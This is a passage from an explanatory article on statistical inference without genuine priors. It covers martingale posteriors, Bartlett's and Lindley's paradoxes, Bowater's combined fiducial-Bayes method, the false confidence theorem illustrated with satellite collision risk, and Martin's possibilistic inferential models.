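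They also tested the repair on regressions with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them non-zero. The forecasts assumed that the random errors had the same variance for every observation, which was true in one experiment and false in the other. The 95% intervals for the 50 non-zero coefficients performed as follows.

| Method | Coverage, assumption true | Average length | Coverage, assumption false | Average length |
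|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale posterior | 90.5% | 0.72 | 78.5% | 0.72 |
| Ordinary Bayesian posterior | 90.5% | 0.73 | 78.7% | 0.73 |
| Bagged martingale posterior | 91.4% | 2.77 | 92.4% | 2.84 |

The first two rows agree because the forecasts in this test come from the Bayesian model, as in Doob's result. The false assumption therefore affects an ordinary posterior just as badly. The repair helps when the assumption is false, but it makes the intervals almost four times as long, even when the assumption is true and there is little to gain.

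The main way to avoid the problem is to forecast better, and some recent work uses machine-learning models to do so. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to predict one column of a table from the others. TabPFN's forecasts need not satisfy the martingale condition, which is sufficient but not necessary for the simulation to converge. The paper calls the name "martingale posterior" "somewhat of a misnomer". *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) extends the approach to events that occur at random points with a varying rate.

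Speed is a large part of the appeal of martingale posteriors. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to simulate a complicated posterior, produces draws that depend on one another, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) obtains independent draws, which a computer can produce in parallel. Rossell doubts that the approach needs less computation in general, because it may require solving a separate optimisation problem for every draw. Which method is faster depends on the problem. In one regression by Wang and colleagues, the bagged martingale posterior took 28 seconds, and a bagged version of the ordinary posterior took about 23 minutes.

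## Combining methods when one parameter value is special

For the gauge reading of 2.576, the methods described so far give the customer fairly similar probabilities, from 0.61 to 0.74, that μ lies between 1 and 3 microns. The methods can differ far more when one exact value of the parameter should have a substantial probability of its own, such as an effect of zero for a new treatment that may have no effect.

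Suppose that 100 patients take a new drug and their blood pressure falls by 2.576 points on average. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 10, so the average has a standard error of 1, and the likelihood for the true average fall μ is the same as for the gauge. Before the trial, the researchers thought there was a 40% chance that the drug did nothing. The claim that μ is exactly zero is a *sharp hypothesis*. The fiducial distribution N(2.576, 1) gives this hypothesis a probability of zero, because a continuous distribution does so for every single value.

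Bowater (2022), in *Sharp hypotheses and organic fiducial inference*, considers such beliefs common. For example, a new drug often acts on the body much like the standard one, so the two may well have the same risk of side effects. Analysts usually ignore these beliefs, and Bowater thinks this makes many of their conclusions dishonest.

### Bartlett's paradox

To use Bayes' theorem, the researchers must also say how large the effect is likely to be if it is not zero. Suppose they use a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, the *prior spread*. The observed average then follows N(0, 1) if the drug does nothing and N(0, 1 + s²) if it does something. At 2.576 the first density is 0.0145. With a spread of 2 the second is 0.0919, so

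P(μ = 0 | data) = (0.4 × 0.0145) / (0.4 × 0.0145 + 0.6 × 0.0919) = 0.095.

| Prior spread of non-zero effects | Density of the result if the effect is not zero | Posterior probability of zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0919 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.0384 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

As the prior widens, it moves probability to effects much too large to produce an average of 2.576. The result becomes less and less probable under the hypothesis of a non-zero effect, and the posterior probability that the effect is zero tends to 1. This happens for any observed average. The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed it out in 1957 and called the limit "silly". A flat prior is therefore useless here, although it causes no trouble when the laboratory only wants to estimate μ.

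Bowater denies that a wide prior expresses ignorance, and he sees a paradox here only for people who think it does. But people who agree with him must still choose a spread for the prior, and increasing it from 2 to 10 doubles the probability that the parameter is zero.

### Lindley's paradox

Lindley described a related problem in the same year, in which the prior stays fixed while the sample grows. In Bowater's version, individual observations have a standard deviation of 4, non-zero effects follow N(0, 16), and zero again has a prior probability of 0.4. The observed average is always 2.576 standard errors above zero, so the P value stays at 0.01.

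| Number of patients | Observed average | Posterior probability of zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

As the number of patients grows, the probability of zero tends to 1, although a significance test would reject zero every time. The arithmetic is the same as in Bartlett's paradox, because only the ratio of the prior spread to the standard error matters. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, which has the same effect as doubling the prior spread.

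With 5,000 patients, the standard error is 0.057. The density of the observed average is then 0.256 if the effect is zero and 0.100 if it is nonzero. An average of 0.15 fits a zero effect badly but fits the alternative even worse, because N(0, 16) puts only about 2% of its probability within two standard errors of 0.15.

Bowater does not think a P value measures how well a hypothesis fits the data, so he states the paradox in terms of densities. The height of a standard normal curve at a value drawn from it is 0.2821 on average. At 3.29 standard errors from zero, where the P value is 0.001, the height is 0.0018, less than 1% of that average. Most people would say such a result fits a zero effect poorly, yet the posterior probability of zero still tends to 1 as the sample grows. Bowater argues that with so much data, earlier opinions about the size of non-zero effects should hardly matter.

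They do stop mattering for estimation. If the effect in the 5,000 patients is not zero, its posterior is close to N(0.146, 0.0032) under almost any smooth prior. But the comparison with zero still depends on how much probability the prior put near 0.146, however much data we collect.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can defend every figure in both tables as the right answer for someone who holds the prior used to calculate it. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 drugs do nothing, and the effects of the rest are drawn from a normal distribution with a spread of 100 points. If each drug goes through a trial like the one above, about 58 useless drugs and 24 effective ones will give an average within 0.05 of 2.576. So 71% of the drugs with this result are useless, which matches the answer from Bayes' theorem.

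The figure looks wrong because no one believes the spread is 100, which would imply that most drugs with any effect change blood pressure by more than 50 points. A researcher who knows roughly what such drugs can do might choose a spread between 2 and 10, which gives zero effect a probability between 0.09 and 0.20. That range is wide, but it reflects real disagreement about how much these drugs change blood pressure.

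The Bayesian can also point out that the trials in Lindley's paradox have different results, even though they share a P value. The average effect was 3.26 in the trial with 10 patients and 0.15 in the trial with 5,000. If real effects are typically around 4, a real effect as small as 0.15 would be unlikely, and an effect of zero is a reasonable explanation. Researchers who think many drugs have small effects should use a prior with a smaller spread. With a spread of 0.2 instead of 4, the probability of zero effect after 5,000 patients falls from 0.63 to 0.10.

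A single drug would not normally produce this sequence of results either. If its true effect is not zero, the number of standard errors between the sample average and zero tends to grow with the sample size, and the posterior probability that the effect is zero tends to 0.

So neither paradox shows an error in Bayes' theorem. They show that a Bayesian who tests a sharp hypothesis needs a serious opinion about the alternatives and cannot rely on a large sample to make up for a careless one. This is a real burden for someone who has no such opinion. James Berger and Thomas Sellke worked out in 1987 how low the posterior probability of zero can go. For the trial of 100 patients, it depends on which priors for the non-zero effects one allows:

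| Priors allowed for non-zero effects | Lowest possible probability of zero |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 0.093 |
| Any prior that treats benefit and harm alike | 0.046 |
| Any prior at all | 0.024 |

The last figure requires a prior that puts all its probability on an effect of exactly 2.576. The range has no useful upper limit, since a wide enough prior brings the probability that the effect is zero as close to 1 as one likes. Bowater therefore sees little value in reporting the whole range.

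### Bowater's combined method

Bowater's own solution needs a prior probability for zero but no prior for the other values. He first proposed it in the 2022 paper and developed it further in 2025. He imagines an experiment that picks one of two fixed values for μ. With probability 0.4 it picks zero, and with probability 0.6 it picks some other value, which will be called B here. Nobody knows what B is. If the researchers knew it, they could calculate the density of the result given B and apply Bayes' theorem to the two values. Since they don't, Bowater estimates that density from the data:

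1. Find a post-data distribution for μ under each hypothesis separately. If the effect is zero, μ is 0. If not, the researchers know nothing else about μ, and the fiducial argument gives N(2.576, 1).
2. Average the likelihood over each of these distributions.
3. Put the two averages into Bayes' theorem with the prior probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

For a zero effect there is nothing to average, and the density of the result is

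e^(−2.576²/2) / √(2π) = 0.0145.

For a non-zero effect, the average likelihood is the density that one would predict for the result of a second trial of the same size. The uncertainty about μ has a variance of 1, and the second trial's own error adds another 1, so the prediction is N(2.576, 2). Its height at 2.576 is

1 / √(2π × 2) = 0.2821.

The probability of zero effect is therefore

(0.4 × 0.0145) / (0.4 × 0.0145 + 0.6 × 0.2821) = 0.0058 / 0.1750 = 0.033.

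The complete post-data distribution has 3.3% of its probability at exactly zero and spreads the rest as N(2.576, 1).

If the average is z standard errors from zero, the method multiplies the odds that the parameter is zero by √2 × e^(−z²/2). The sample size and the prior spread do not appear in this factor, so neither paradox can arise. With a P value of 0.01, the probability that the parameter is zero is 0.033 whether there are 10 patients or 5,000.

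Researchers who have some idea of the likely effects can include it as a weight function, as in the weak fiducial argument, but doing so usually makes little difference. Weights with the shape of the N(0, 4) prior change the probability only from 0.033 to 0.034. It also hardly matters here whether the special hypothesis is exactly zero or a narrow interval around it. With an interval from −0.2 to 0.2, the probability is 0.035.

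The method also works for counts. In one of Bowater's examples, 16 patients have tried two similar drugs, and 4 of them prefer the new one. The prior probability that between 49% and 51% of all patients would prefer it is 0.3. The combined method lowers this to 0.07. Bayes' theorem with equal weight on all other percentages lowers it only to about 0.17.

### Using the data twice

The method uses the observed average of 2.576 to form a distribution for μ if μ is not zero, and then to judge how well that distribution predicts the same average, so the prediction naturally looks good. The method gives the observed average a density of 0.2821, but a prior that treats benefit and harm alike cannot give it a density above 0.1995. Researchers who considered benefit and harm equally likely before the trial therefore could not get a probability as low as 0.033 from Bayes' theorem, whatever sizes of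 effect they expected.

Murray Aitkin's 1991 *posterior Bayes factors* have the same feature. An ordinary Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by averaging the likelihood over each one's prior, but Aitkin averaged it over each one's posterior. With a flat prior on non-zero effects, the posterior for those effects is N(2.576, 1), and Aitkin's method also gives 0.033.

Aitkin's proposal had a hostile reception. According to Bowater, several published comments objected that it does not combine the priors with the likelihood as Bayes' theorem requires. Bowater adds that the priors Aitkin recommends, such as Jeffreys' prior, depend on the model for the data and so cannot describe what anyone knew beforehand. In his 2025 paper, he also objects that Aitkin's method generally gives a different answer from Bayes' theorem even when the complete prior is known. This would be the case if a random draw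 decided whether the effect was zero and, if it was not, another draw from a known population fixed its size.

Bowater says that his own method avoids this objection because it has no prior for B. He also defends using the data twice. The Bayesian step treats B as fixed, and someone who knew B and learned that the effect was not zero would already know μ, so they could learn nothing more about it from the data. On this view, the Bayesian step uses the data only to choose between the two values, so Bowater can still use the data in the fiducial argument to infer B.

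This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the suspicion that the method favours the non-zero hypothesis. If B is the true effect, the density of the result given B averages 0.2821 over repeated trials, so Bowater's estimate is right on average. But if the drug does nothing, the density given a B of 3 points averages only 0.030, and the method still puts it at 0.2821. The fiducial step assumes that B produced the data, but the Bayesian step is supposed to determine whether it did.

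A researcher could avoid using the data twice by splitting the patients into two groups of 50. Suppose both groups have an average of 2.576. The first group gives a fiducial distribution of N(2.576, 2) for a non-zero effect, which predicts N(2.576, 4) for the second group's average. The density of the second group's result is then 0.1995 if the effect is not zero and 0.0537 if it is, and the probability of zero is 0.15 instead of 0.033. However, this method ignores the first group's evidence about whether the effect is zero, and a different split could give a different answer. Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional Bayes factors* of 1995 use a fraction of the likelihood to form the distribution for a non-zero effect and the rest to compare the two hypotheses, so no one has to choose how to split the patients. Statisticians received them much better than Aitkin's proposal, but Bowater thinks the same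 criticisms apply to both.

### A sharp hypothesis that no data can confirm

If the average change in blood pressure is exactly zero, the result could not fit the hypothesis of no effect any better. The combined method then gives

(0.4 × 0.3989) / (0.4 × 0.3989 + 0.6 × 0.2821) = 0.485.

This is the highest probability it can reach from a starting point of 0.4, however many patients take part. With Lindley's N(0, 16) prior, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.69 when the average is zero in 10 patients and 0.98 when it is zero in 5,000.

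The method multiplies the odds that the effect is zero by at most √2, or 1.41. It raises those odds only if the average is within 0.83 standard errors of zero. When a drug has no effect, the average falls outside that range in 40% of trials, and the method then lowers the probability of the true hypothesis. Larger trials do not reduce this percentage.

The result also depends on whether researchers analyse their data together or in stages. Suppose that two trials of the same size both give an average of exactly zero. Pooling them gives a probability of 0.485, but using the 0.485 from the first trial as the prior probability for the second gives 0.57. Bowater could reply that after the first trial the researchers are no longer ignorant about non-zero effects, so they must go back to the pooled data, just as users of fiducial distributions must in Lindley's waiting-time example. That restores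 a single answer, but the pooled probability never rises above 0.485.

This caution has some merit. An average of zero is consistent with either no effect or a tiny one, and a person who knows nothing about the size of non-zero effects cannot call tiny ones improbable. But researchers usually want to know whether the effect is too small to matter. If they replace zero with an interval extending three standard errors either side of it, an average of zero gives the interval a probability of 0.99. The method can therefore confirm that an effect is negligible if the trial is large enough, although Bowater intends it for intervals that are narrow compared with the remaining uncertainty.

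Bowater concedes that the method may overcorrect. Someone who thought that the drug might have a very large effect should find zero more probable once the data have ruled out large effects, and the method cannot allow for this. For such people, the 2025 paper takes a weighted average of the Bayesian answer and the combined one. The person imagines a population of effects, and the weight κ on the Bayesian answer is the share of that population whose make-up they know. Bowater expects a κ between 0 and 0.3 to suit most cases.

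| Prior spread | Bayes' theorem | Combined method | Weighted average, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.033 | 0.17 |

The average brings back part of the sensitivity that the combined method was meant to remove. It also keeps κ at 0.2 whatever the data are, which is hard to justify if κ is a share of a population. With a spread of 100, the result has an overall density of only 0.008 under the known part of the population, while Bowater estimates it at 0.175 under the unknown part. Bayes' theorem would therefore lower the known part's share from 20% to about 1%, and the probability of zero would be 0.04 instead of 0.17.

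### Different methods for different parameters

Most models have several unknown parameters, and a researcher may know a lot about one and nothing about another. Bowater (2020), in *Integrated organic inference (IOI)*, distinguishes three states of knowledge about a parameter, supposing that the values of all the others are known, and matches a method to each:

- A person who knows little or nothing uses the fiducial argument.
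- A person who thinks one value may well be right, but otherwise knows little, uses a method called *bispatial inference*.
- A person who can describe their knowledge with a prior uses Bayes' theorem.

Bispatial inference starts from a P value. In the blood pressure trial, the claim that μ is zero or less is equivalent to the claim that at most 0.5% of future trials of this size would give an average of 2.576 or more. The researcher judges how probable the second claim is, considering any earlier belief in a zero effect, then gives the first claim the same probability. Two years later Bowater admitted that he had not properly explained why a small P value should count against the hypothesis, or how to turn it into a probability. The combined method replaced bispatial inference, and Bowater now calls the whole scheme the *fiducial-Bayes fusion*.

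The scheme gives a *conditional distribution* for each parameter, which is its post-data distribution if the others are known. To get a joint distribution, Bowater uses a *Gibbs sampler*, a computer simulation that starts from arbitrary values, draws a new value for each parameter in turn from its conditional distribution, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. If the conditional distributions all belong to one joint distribution, the simulated values normally settle into that distribution. In ordinary Bayesian work the conditional distributions always belong to one, because the statistician derives them from a single joint posterior. When they come from different methods, there may be no joint distribution that is consistent with all of them.

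### When the conditional distributions conflict

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug affects blood pressure and whether it affects heart rate. One method assigns probability 0.8 to an effect on blood pressure if the drug affects heart rate, and 0.2 if it does not. Another assigns probability 0.5 to an effect on heart rate whether or not the drug affects blood pressure. No joint distribution can agree with both methods, because the two effects are dependent under the first and independent under the second.

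The Gibbs sampler still runs, but its output depends on the order of the draws.

| Order of the draws in each cycle | Probability of both effects | Probability of each effect alone considered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Blood pressure, then heart rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.325 | 0.50 |

The last conditional distribution in each cycle always holds exactly in the output, but the other one may not. Bowater usually recommends updating one randomly chosen parameter at each step instead.

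The conditional distributions conflict in Bowater's analysis of nine observations with an average of 2.1 and a sample standard deviation of 3. The mean μ has a prior probability of 0.33 of lying between −0.2 and 0.2, and the researcher knows nothing beforehand about the true standard deviation σ. The combined method gives the distribution of μ for each value of σ, and the fiducial argument gives the distribution of σ for each value of μ. The correlation between μ and σ is 0.075 when the sampler draws μ first in each cycle and 0.120 when it draws σ first, a difference too large to be chance.

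The source of the conflict is easiest to see when the special value is exactly zero. Given σ, the combined method sets the odds on zero from the number of standard errors between the average and zero. The fiducial distribution for σ is consistent only with a joint distribution in which those odds are also inversely proportional to σ. Bayes' theorem with a fixed, wide prior spread would include such a factor, which also produces Bartlett's and Lindley's paradoxes. The combined method avoids the paradoxes by removing this factor, but then conflicts with the fiducial distribution for σ.

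Bowater handles the conflict by accepting the joint distribution whose conditional distributions come closest to the ones he started with, and he assumes that the sampler finds it. The conflict does little harm in this example because, with two parameters, the order of the draws does not change the distribution of either one alone. The probability that μ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 is therefore 0.105 in either order.

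The 2022 paper also shows how to avoid the conflict here. It applies the combined method to μ and σ together by finding their joint fiducial distribution under each hypothesis and averaging the likelihood over both parameters. This gives a probability of 0.092. Bowater considers the difference from 0.105 small compared with the uncertainty about the prior probability of 0.33.

With three or more parameters, the order can also affect the distribution of a single parameter. Bowater therefore runs the sampler in several very different orders and compares the results. For example, in the 2023 paper he analyses 100 pairs of measurements from a joint normal distribution. He uses Bayes' theorem for the two means and two variances, with priors equivalent to 50 earlier observations of one quantity and 100 of the other, and the fiducial argument for the correlation. He found no detectable difference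 between the results from the different orders.

Such a check has to include the relationships between parameters. In the doctor's example, looking at each effect separately would give 0.50 in every order and miss the conflict. Complete agreement would show that the conditional distributions fit together, but they still might not be sensible.

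## Checking whether the resulting distribution can be trusted

Fiducial distributions, posteriors from default priors and Bowater's combined method all give probabilities without a genuine prior. A customer told the chance is 61% may reasonably ask why anyone should believe it. We usually can't check the figure as we would check a rain forecast, because we seldom learn the true value. Martin (2025) points out in *Possibilistic inferential models* that we can still test the method by working out what it would do with data from a known true value.

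The standard is the one Martin proposed for default priors, that a method should only rarely give a high probability to a false statement. If a method meets this standard and gives a statement a high probability, it is safe to infer that the statement is true, because otherwise a rare event would have occurred. Fisher's significance tests use the same reasoning, which does not involve updating earlier beliefs. The standard is stricter than coverage because it applies to every statement about the parameter, while coverage concerns only the intervals that a method produces.

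### The false confidence theorem

In 2019 Michael Balch, Martin and Scott Ferson proved that no ordinary probability distribution for a continuous parameter can meet this standard. Suppose a method turns data x into a distribution Q_x. For a statement H about the parameter, the *false confidence rate* is

FCR(α, H) = the largest value of P_θ{Q_X(H) > 1 − α} over all θ that make H false.

The false confidence rate of a statement H is the highest chance, over all the cases where H is false, that the method gives H a probability above 1 − α. By the *false confidence theorem*, if a method's distributions have a density, then for any α between 0 and 1 and any rate below 1, some statement has a false confidence rate above that rate. So however high a probability someone demands before believing a statement, some false statement will reach it almost every time. The theorem covers fiducial distributions,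 confidence distributions and posteriors from any prior.

In the gauge example, the fiducial distribution for a reading x is N(x, 1), which puts at most 4% of its probability between 1.95 and 2.05 microns because the range is so narrow. The method therefore assigns at least 96% probability to the statement "μ is outside this range" whatever the reading, even if μ is exactly 2 and the statement is false. Narrowing the range around 2 can bring that probability as close to 100% as one likes.

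### Satellites on a collision course

Balch and colleagues found the problem in satellite navigation, where navigators have to decide whether two objects will collide. In a simplified version, the unknown is the two-dimensional displacement between the objects at closest approach. They collide if the true distance is less than R, the sum of their radii. Tracking estimates the displacement with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in each direction. As with the drilled hole, a flat prior gives a round normal posterior centred on the estimate.

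The collision probability is the share of this posterior within R of zero displacement. It is highest when the estimated miss distance is zero, and is then

1 − exp{−R²/(2σ²)}.

| Position error σ | Highest possible collision probability |
|---|---|
| Half of R | 86% |
| R | 39% |
| 3R | 5.4% |
| 10R | 0.5% |
| 100R | 0.005% |

With a tracking error of 10R, the posterior probability of a safe pass is at least 99.5% whatever the tracking data, even for satellites that are about to hit each other head-on. Less accurate tracking raises this minimum further, an effect known as *probability dilution*. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a paper from NASA's collision-risk programme, Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge that the collision probability can give a false sense of safety.

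A navigator can partly allow for this by moving the satellite even when the collision probability is small, for example whenever it exceeds 1 in 10,000. This rule catches 98% of head-on collisions when the error is 10R, but none when the error is 100R, because the probability then can never exceed 1 in 20,000.

### Are the false statements contrived?

One objection to the false confidence theorem is that it relies on statements contrived to make the method look bad. A commenter in *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, compares this to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, and being wrong about that is not paradoxical. The commenter also thinks a low collision probability is correct for two satellites that we know nothing about.

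The bullet-hole comparison fits the range from 1.95 to 2.05 microns, which nobody would ask about without knowing the answer, but not the satellites, whose size determines the statement before anyone collects data. Martin adds that the size of a set of values should not matter, because data are compatible with a statement if they are compatible with at least one value that makes it true. A Bayesian will disagree, since size matters whenever the prior spreads its probability over the values. Martin suspects that false confidence tends to arise for non-linear functions of the parameters, such as a distance or a ratio, but nobody has yet described exactly which statements it affects.

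The second part of the comment is stronger. Suppose the true displacements of many passing pairs really are spread evenly over a region much wider than 10R. Then about 1 in 200 pairs with an estimated miss distance of zero will collide, which matches the posterior probability. Every pair that does collide will have had a safety probability of at least 99.5%. Both frequencies are correct, but the first matters for deciding about one pass and the second for judging whether the system can ever give a strong warning.

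If a random process draws the parameter from the prior, the method gives a false statement a probability above 1 − α in at most a fraction α of cases. The theorem still holds for particular values of the parameter, but those values come up too rarely to push the average rate above α. Without such a process, the average rate may exceed α.

### Dawid's theorem on calibration

In 1982 Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must be certain that they are *well calibrated*, which might seem to guarantee that their forecasts can be trusted. Suppose such a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, learns whether it rained, and updates by Bayes' theorem. A rule then picks out an endless series of days using only what the forecaster knew before each forecast, such as all days with a forecast close to 30%. For any such rule, the forecaster must give probability one to the claim that, in the long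 run, the proportion of rainy days in the series will match the average forecast.

That certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior. Suppose one forecaster believes that each day independently has a 30% chance of rain, and another believes the chance is 60%. Both are coherent, and each is certain of being well calibrated, but at most one of them is right. If it rained on exactly those days when a coherent forecaster gave rain a probability below one half, that forecaster would be badly calibrated despite following the rules of probability.

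A laboratory with an N(0, 4) prior likewise calculates that its 95% credible intervals will contain the true excess for 95% of parts. If the true excesses have a standard deviation of 6 microns instead of 2, the intervals will contain it for only 78%. The laboratory could discover this by measuring some of the parts again with a much better instrument, but not by further calculation from the prior. Dawid's theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome, but a forecaster seldom learns the true value of a parameter.

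### A distribution made for one question

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the flat prior but argue that it does not apply to confidence distributions. They build one directly for the miss distance, using the method that gave 46% for the drilled hole. In their example, the satellites collide if they pass within R = 2 of each other, the estimated distance is 5, and the error in each direction is 2.5. The probability of a collision is 5% under the flat-prior posterior and 22% under the confidence distribution. The true distance is 1.99, so the satellites just collide. The 90% credible interval starts at 2.01 and misses the true distance, while the 90% confidence interval starts at zero and includes it.

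With an error of 10R, the two methods are much further apart.

| Estimated miss distance | Flat-prior collision probability | Confidence in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10R | 0.3% | 61% |
| 20R | 0.07% | 14% |
| 30R | 0.006% | 1.1% |

If the satellites collide, confidence in a safe pass exceeds 95% in at most 5% of cases. *Space Oddity?* likewise finds that the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased, but that highly accurate inference about the miss distance is possible.

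The values in the last column would be very poor betting odds. If true displacements are spread evenly, only 0.3% of pairs with an estimated distance of 10R collide, not 61%. A navigator who insisted on catching 95% of collisions would have to move the satellite for any estimate below about 24.5R, or about 630 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. With an error of 100R, that number rises to about 63,000. According to Cunen and colleagues, well-informed analysts instead treat a high collision probability as a sign of danger, but do not take a low one as a guarantee of safety.

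Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that a confidence distribution is a probability distribution, so the false confidence theorem applies to it. Suppose the true miss distance is 2 metres and the error is 4 metres in each direction. Whatever the data, the confidence distribution gives more than 95% probability to the false statement that the distance is either at most 1.5 metres or at least 2.5 metres. They conclude that confidence distributions are reliable only for one-sided statements about a single parameter.

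They also grant that a navigator cares only about the one-sided statement that the distance is below R. Cunen and colleagues are therefore right about the satellites, but their title is an overstatement. Anyone with a different question needs a new confidence distribution, and there is no general method for finding one with the ordinary rules of probability.

### Possibility in place of probability

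Martin's own remedy is to stop requiring a single probability for each statement. An *inferential model* turns data into a lower and an upper probability for every statement about the parameter. The current version starts from the *relative likelihood*, which compares each value of the parameter with the best-fitting one:

R(x, θ) = f(x | θ) / (largest value of f(x | θ′) over all θ′).

The *possibility contour* then measures how unusual such a poor fit would be if θ were the true value:

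c_x(θ) = P_θ{R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)}.

It equals 1 at the best-fitting value and falls as the fit gets worse. For the gauge, it is the confidence curve described earlier, which is 0.12 high at 1 micron and 0.67 high at 3 microns.

The upper probability of a statement is the highest point of the contour among the values that make the statement true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite statement. When the customer asks whether μ lies between 1 and 3 microns, the upper probability is 1 because the range includes the reading. The highest point outside the range is 0.67, so the lower probability is 0.33. This calculation takes a maximum, whereas ordinary probability adds up areas, so the width of a range does not by itself affect the result.

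The guarantee, which Martin calls *strong validity*, is that for every true value θ and every α

P_θ{c_X(θ) ≤ α} ≤ α.

All values where the contour is at least 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set. The contour also limits false confidence. The lower probability of a false statement is at most 1 − c_x(true value), because the true value is among those that make the statement false. This bound exceeds 0.95 in at most 5% of samples. The same 5% limit covers all false statements at once, including any that an adversary chooses after seeing the data.

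For the satellites with an error of 10R and an estimated distance of zero, the collision probability ranges from 0.5% to 100%, so tracking has ruled out almost nothing. At an estimated distance of 30R, it ranges from 0 to 1.5%, which is a fairly strong assurance of safety.

### Reading a distribution off the contour

Martin does not expect statisticians to give up probability distributions soon, so he shows how to extract one. His example has a single observation x from a gamma distribution with known shape n and unknown scale θ, with n = 7 and x = 14. This could describe seven lamps that fail at a constant rate and burn for 14 thousand hours in total, with θ as their mean lifetime in thousands of hours. The contour is

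c_x(θ) = P_θ{(X/θ)⁷ e^(−X/θ) ≤ (14/θ)⁷ e^(−14/θ)}.

It peaks at a mean lifetime of 14/7 = 2 and falls to 0.32 at 3 and 0.04 at 1. The distribution of X/θ doesn't depend on θ, so a computer can find these values by simulation.

To draw a value from the new distribution:

1. Pick a height α at random between 0 and 1.
2. Find the two lifetimes, one below 2 and one above, where the contour has that height.
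3. Choose one of them by tossing a fair coin.

The probability that the mean lifetime is at most t is then c_x(t)/2 for t up to 2, and 1 − c_x(t)/2 for larger t. Martin calls this distribution an *inner probabilistic approximation*. For every α, it gives the set of values whose contour is at least α a probability of exactly 1 − α.

| Statement about the mean lifetime | Lower and upper probability | Distribution from the contour | Posterior from the prior 1/θ |
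|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Between 1.13 and 4.04 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Above 3 | 0 to 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Between 3 and 5 | 0 to 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The last two columns differ because the requirement does not fix how to divide the probability between the two ends of each interval. Martin recommends equal shares. The posterior's split varies with the height but still satisfies the requirement. In *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, Martin (2023) proves that the posterior from the right Haar prior always satisfies it in models with Fraser's group structure, where that posterior coincides with the fiducial distribution. In Martin's view, this is why fiducial intervals have exact coverage in those models.

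The credible sets taken from the contour keep their exact coverage because the sets themselves haven't changed. One-sided bounds may lose exact coverage. With equal shares, the 95% lower bound for the lamps is correct 96.3% of the time and the 95% upper bound 93.7%. Control of false confidence is lost because the result is an ordinary probability distribution, so the false confidence theorem applies to it.

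Coverage still holds for linear functions of the parameters, but generally not for other functions. For the satellites' two displacements, the contour's level sets are circles around the estimate, and they give the same circular normal distribution as the flat prior. Adding up its probability outside the collision radius again gives 99.5%. Martin advises first finding the contour for the quantity of interest, here the distance, and only then extracting a distribution.

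Martin tests this on a classic problem, the difference between the means of two normal populations with unknown and possibly unequal variances. The simulation had 10,000 pairs of samples, with 3 observations in the first sample of each pair and 20 in the second.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem with Jeffreys' prior | 86.1% | 2.31 |
| Bayes' theorem with the right Haar prior (also Fisher's answer) | 92.9% | 3.26 |
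| Welch's t-test | 88.1% | 2.79 |
| Distribution from the contour | 90.4% | 2.71 |

The new method comes closest to 90%, and its intervals are shorter than the t-test's. These results are from a single setting, chosen to be badly unbalanced so that differences would show.

### Belief functions

Inferential models belong to a larger family that began with Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s. In the drug trial with three recoveries out of ten, the fiducial argument gave a random interval for the cure rate instead of a single value, and Dempster kept the interval. The *belief* in a statement about the cure rate is the probability that the statement is true for every value in the interval, and the *plausibility* is the probability that it is true for at least one. The claim that the cure rate is below one half has a belief of 0.83 and a plausibility of 0.95. Dempster would report 0.83 for the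 claim, 0.05 against it and 0.12 for "don't know".

This handles counts well, but it does not remove false confidence. For the gauge, each error leads to a single value of μ, so Dempster's belief function is just the fiducial distribution. Liu (2026) explains in *Inferential Models* how the original inferential models change this by predicting the unseen error with a random set before inferring anything about μ. Here, one draws Z from N(0, 1) and predicts that the error lies between −|Z| and |Z|, which puts μ within |Z| of 2.576. That whole range lies between 1 and 3 microns only if |Z| is below 0.424, which has probability 0.33, the same lower probability as before.

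A known limit on the parameter can make the random set miss every allowed value. Liu describes *elastic* sets, which stretch just far enough to include one. Suppose μ cannot be negative and the gauge reads −2. The random range around −2 falls short of zero 95% of the time and has to stretch to reach it, so the belief that μ is exactly zero is 0.95. The error guarantee still holds, but few people would be that sure μ is exactly zero from a reading that shows mostly measurement error.

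Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, surveys the field and finds difficulties with most approaches, but not with Cuzzolin's own, which replaces the ordinary probabilities for the data with belief functions. Dempster's method and its descendants need an equation with an unobservable random variable, and the model for the data does not determine that equation uniquely. Using random sets to predict the variable adds another choice with no link to anything observable. Martin's likelihood version avoids both choices. Cuzzolin classes likelihood-based methods as possibility theory rather than full belief functions because they produce only nested sets. Martin and colleagues regard the nesting as an advantage because the combination of nesting and coverage prevents false confidence.

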